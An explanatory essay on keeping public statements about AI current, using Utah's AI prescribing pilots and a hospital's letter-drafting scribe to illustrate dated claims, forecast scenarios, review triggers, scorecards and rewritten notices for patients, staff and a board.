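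Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a statement of this kind. The office temporarily exempts companies from state rules so that they can try out AI under supervision. One of them, Doctronic, has an AI that renews existing prescriptions. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office says it has received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. It adds that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request and that it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

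The weak point in the office's update is the statement that the tool has been live for "approximately three months". The pilot has been running since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, so the update must be from about April. Someone who reads it in December could easily conclude that the pilot began in September.

A statement that names a specific system can stay true when another system is authorised to do more. In April, Utah officials wrote to the medical board that Doctronic's AI may not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, the state authorised another company's AI to do so. This did not affect the statement about Doctronic, but "AI in Utah does not start new prescriptions" would have become false.

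A dated statement can still mislead if the supplier changes the software. When version 4.3 arrives, the 200 drafts are evidence about a version the hospital no longer uses, and the hospital may not know this unless its contract requires the supplier to give notice. A date at the foot of the page also tends to get lost when someone copies the statement into a leaflet or news story, so the date belongs in the sentence itself.

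### Scenarios

Unlike a dated statement, a small set of scenarios can help a board plan next year's budget by showing how much the future might vary. The hospital first picks a date and one quantity, here the share of draft letters that clinicians have to correct, which is 40% today. It then divides the possible results into a few ranges that cover every outcome without overlapping. It gives each range a probability, making sure the probabilities add up to 100%, and decides what it would do in each case.

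| Drafts that need correcting in December 2027 | Probability | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third | 30% | Renew its typing contract for a year |
| Between a tenth and a third | 50% | Renew it for six months |
| Less than a tenth | 20% | Let it end and retrain the typists it employs |

If two scenarios lead to the same decision, the hospital can merge them.

The International AI Safety Report also uses scenarios. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* and CADE, AI progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate. This list is useful to planners who had considered only one of those paths. But it covers every possible outcome, so without probabilities nothing could prove it wrong, and readers can pick whichever path they already believed in.

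Readers also tend to treat a vivid scenario as a prediction, as some news reports did with *AI 2027*. Detail makes this worse, because each added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen. A story with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of happening in full. A range for a measured quantity is less vivid, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a story.

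### Review triggers and the Utah prescribing pilot

A review trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that obliges an organisation to revise a statement. Utah goes further by using measurements to decide what an AI may do. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone app. The AI may choose only from a list of low-risk creams and gels.

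The physicians' part shrinks in three stages, which Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes.

| Stage | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
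| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

The pilot moves between stages "on evidence, not on schedule", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. To move to the next stage, the AI has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time with no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

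Evidence from 100 patients is fairly weak, however. If r is the true rate of serious events and n patients have had none, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result comes from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

With 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and with 500, as high as 0.6%. The rate for acne creams is almost certainly far lower because the creams are mild, but the pilot will have added little to what doctors already knew.

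The 95% target has a similar problem. An AI whose true agreement rate with physicians was 92% would still agree with them on at least 95 of 100 cases about 18% of the time. Over 300 cases, its chance of reaching 95% falls to about 3%. The office's own description requires agreement across "hundreds of cases", which is a much better test than 100.

Monthly sampling is even worse at finding rare mistakes. If five of a month's prescriptions are faulty, a 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Physicians will still see some of the faulty prescriptions, because they review every case with a side effect.

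Utah has already changed one of its thresholds. In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) described a rule that physicians would review Doctronic's output for the first 250 patients. The office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. Under the old rule, 240 renewals for high blood pressure and ten for depression would have counted as evidence about both.

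Even with these rules, the state's wording can mislead. The office answers the question of whether an AI tool will diagnose patients by saying that a licensed clinician "reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". For Nolla, this is true only during the first stage. The office immediately adds that pilots move out of the supervised position based on evidence, but a patient could well read the first sentence as a promise for the whole pilot.

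The medical board was also worried about the later stages. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, because they feared the AI would authorise refills without enough oversight. State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every refill. That showed patients were safe in April more clearly than it showed they would be safe once physicians checked only a sample. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the pilots have continued to grow, and that the hospital groups Intermountain and University of Utah Health have since joined.

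A hospital can set similar triggers for its own statements. For each sentence it publishes, it writes down what would make the sentence false and which observable event or number would show this. It then names a person to watch for that event or number and decides beforehand what that person will do.

Most triggers probably fail because nobody is watching for them. Utah's law requires the office to audit companies and each company to send it a monthly report. A hospital's web page has no such audits or reports, so every statement on it also needs an expiry date, after which the hospital removes it unless someone renews it. Checks need to be frequent too. If a claim can become false at any time and someone checks it once a year, the error will stand for six months on average.

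Chance can also set off a trigger. Suppose the hospital checks 100 letters a month and the rate of serious errors stays at 3%. A trigger set at five errors would go off in about 18% of months, and at least once in 91% of years. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. A trigger set at eight would give a false alarm in about 12% of years, but if the error rate doubled to 6%, it would go off in only one month in four. Checking more letters each month reduces both problems but takes more of clinicians' time.

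### Public scorecards

A scorecard shows readers how an organisation's earlier statements turned out. The organisation keeps every statement with its original wording and date. On a fixed day each year, it marks each one as still true, out of date or impossible to judge, and notes roughly when the out-of-date ones stopped being true. If half of its statements about AI ability lasted less than nine months, it should review them more than once a year.

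An organisation that reports how its past predictions turned out has to include all of them. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives three examples of its team's past predictions, all of them successes. The full record, in which just under half of the predictions were fully right, is much more informative. An organisation that grades itself can also be generous with borderline cases, so it helps to have an outsider grade them.

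A scorecard may make people timid. Someone who knows a claim will be marked in a year has good reason to write one that can't fail, such as "AI may affect some of our services". Asking for probabilities reduces this temptation, because a forecaster who always says 50% gets a mediocre Brier score. But one hospital might make only four forecasts a year, far too few to show whether it forecasts well. Fifty hospitals could pool 200 forecasts a year, though many of these would depend on the same few suppliers and so would be right or wrong together.

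### Rewriting a hospital's sentence

Suppose a hospital's website reads "AI drafts letters; clinicians make decisions". The second half could be a claim about what AI can do, a rule or a description of present practice, and the sentence has no date. The hospital wants to replace it with one that states separately what the system does today, who is responsible, what may change within a year and what would prompt a revision.

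What may change is the hardest part to write. The hospital thinks two changes are plausible by December 2027. In one, the scribe would also suggest diagnoses to clinicians. It probably has some ability to do so already, so the forecast is mainly about permission and use:

- The chance that the supplier will sell a version whose declared purpose includes suggesting diagnoses is 60%.
- If it does, the chance that the hospital will start using that version by December 2027 is 30%.
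- The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

In the other, the hospital would send some routine letters after a clinician had checked only a sample of them, as in Utah's final stage. The hospital gives this a 10% chance. If the two changes are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is 26%. Even if they aren't, it must be between 18% and 28%, so "about one in four" is a fair summary.

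The version for patients is the shortest.

> We last checked this page on 5 December 2026. If you agree, a computer program listens to your appointment and drafts a letter about it. Your clinician reads and corrects the letter before we send it, and is responsible for its contents. Your clinician makes the decisions about your care. We may use AI for more than this in future. There is about a one-in-four chance (25%) that by December 2027 it will suggest diagnoses to clinicians, or draft routine letters that we send without a clinician reading each one. We will change this page before either starts. We will check the page again by 5 June 2027.

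This leaves out the 3% error rate on purpose. That rate is for drafts a clinician hasn't yet read, but a patient would probably take it as the chance of an error in the letter they receive. The hospital hasn't measured that chance, which should be lower.

Staff do need the error rate, because they are the ones who have to catch the errors.

> From 5 December 2026, version 4.2 of the scribe drafts outpatient letters only. In October we checked 200 drafts, and six had an error that could have affected care. We have not checked drafts from appointments with an interpreter, so take extra care with those. Read every draft before you sign it, because you are responsible for the letter. If a draft contains a diagnosis or treatment that nobody mentioned in the appointment, delete it and tell the clinical safety officer the same day. There is an 18% chance that by December 2027 we will use a scribe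 that suggests diagnoses, and a 10% chance that by then clinicians will check only a sample of routine letters. We will train you before either change. We will send a new notice if the supplier changes the software or our monthly checks find more errors.

The board has to decide on contracts and answer for the system, so its version gives the reasoning behind the numbers.

> As of 5 December 2026, the scribe drafts outpatient letters and is not approved for any other use. The rate of serious errors in its drafts is 3% (95% interval 1% to 6%). The medical director is responsible for how we use the scribe, and the clinician who signs a letter is responsible for that letter. We think there is an 18% chance that we will be using a scribe that suggests diagnoses by December 2027. This depends more on whether the supplier offers one (60%) and whether we then approve it (30%) than on better AI.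 We think there is a 10% chance that we will check only a sample of routine letters.

The board's paper also lists the triggers.

| What would prompt a revision | Who watches for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its declared purpose | Contracts manager | Clinicians check 200 new drafts before the update goes live |
| A monthly check of 100 letters finds eight or more serious errors | Clinical safety officer | The hospital pauses the scribe in the clinics concerned and revises all three notices |
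| The UK medical devices regulator registers any scribe that suggests diagnoses | Chief information officer | The board gets a new forecast at its next meeting |
| Nobody has renewed the notices by 5 June 2027 | Board secretary | The notices come down |

The three versions differ in detail but don't contradict one another. This matters because patients can ask to see the board's papers, and many staff are also patients. It would be much worse if the leaflet said AI can't diagnose while the board was discussing when to let it do so.

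### Whether revision costs trust

Press officers may object that readers will lose trust in an organisation that keeps changing its account, or stop reading. There is little direct evidence about this for AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, in which numerical ranges barely reduced trust, and people who were shown the chance of frost lost less trust after a wrong forecast than people who weren't. Both results favour stating the uncertainty at the start. But the participants were responding to uncertain or mistaken forecasts, not to a page that had been revised several times.

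How often a statement changes also depends on what it contains. If the hospital's forecast is about right, the patients' page will need a substantive change about once every four years. The board's figures may change every few months, but board members expect that, as they do with financial forecasts. An organisation that puts benchmark scores in a patient leaflet will have to revise it constantly, so it would do better to leave them out.

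Staff are the group most likely to tire of revisions, and a change they miss could be dangerous. A nurse who has read three notices that changed only a forecast percentage may skip a fourth that changes who checks the medicines. Organisations should therefore announce changes to procedures separately from changes to forecasts, preferably on fixed dates and with training.

A short record of changes also helps. Utah's office lists its changes to the Doctronic agreement in a few sentences, including the new 250-prescription rule and the removal of two drugs from the approved list. It should also have dated each change. If the AI Futures Project had kept a dated record beside its forecasts from the beginning, reporters could have seen how much had changed and when.
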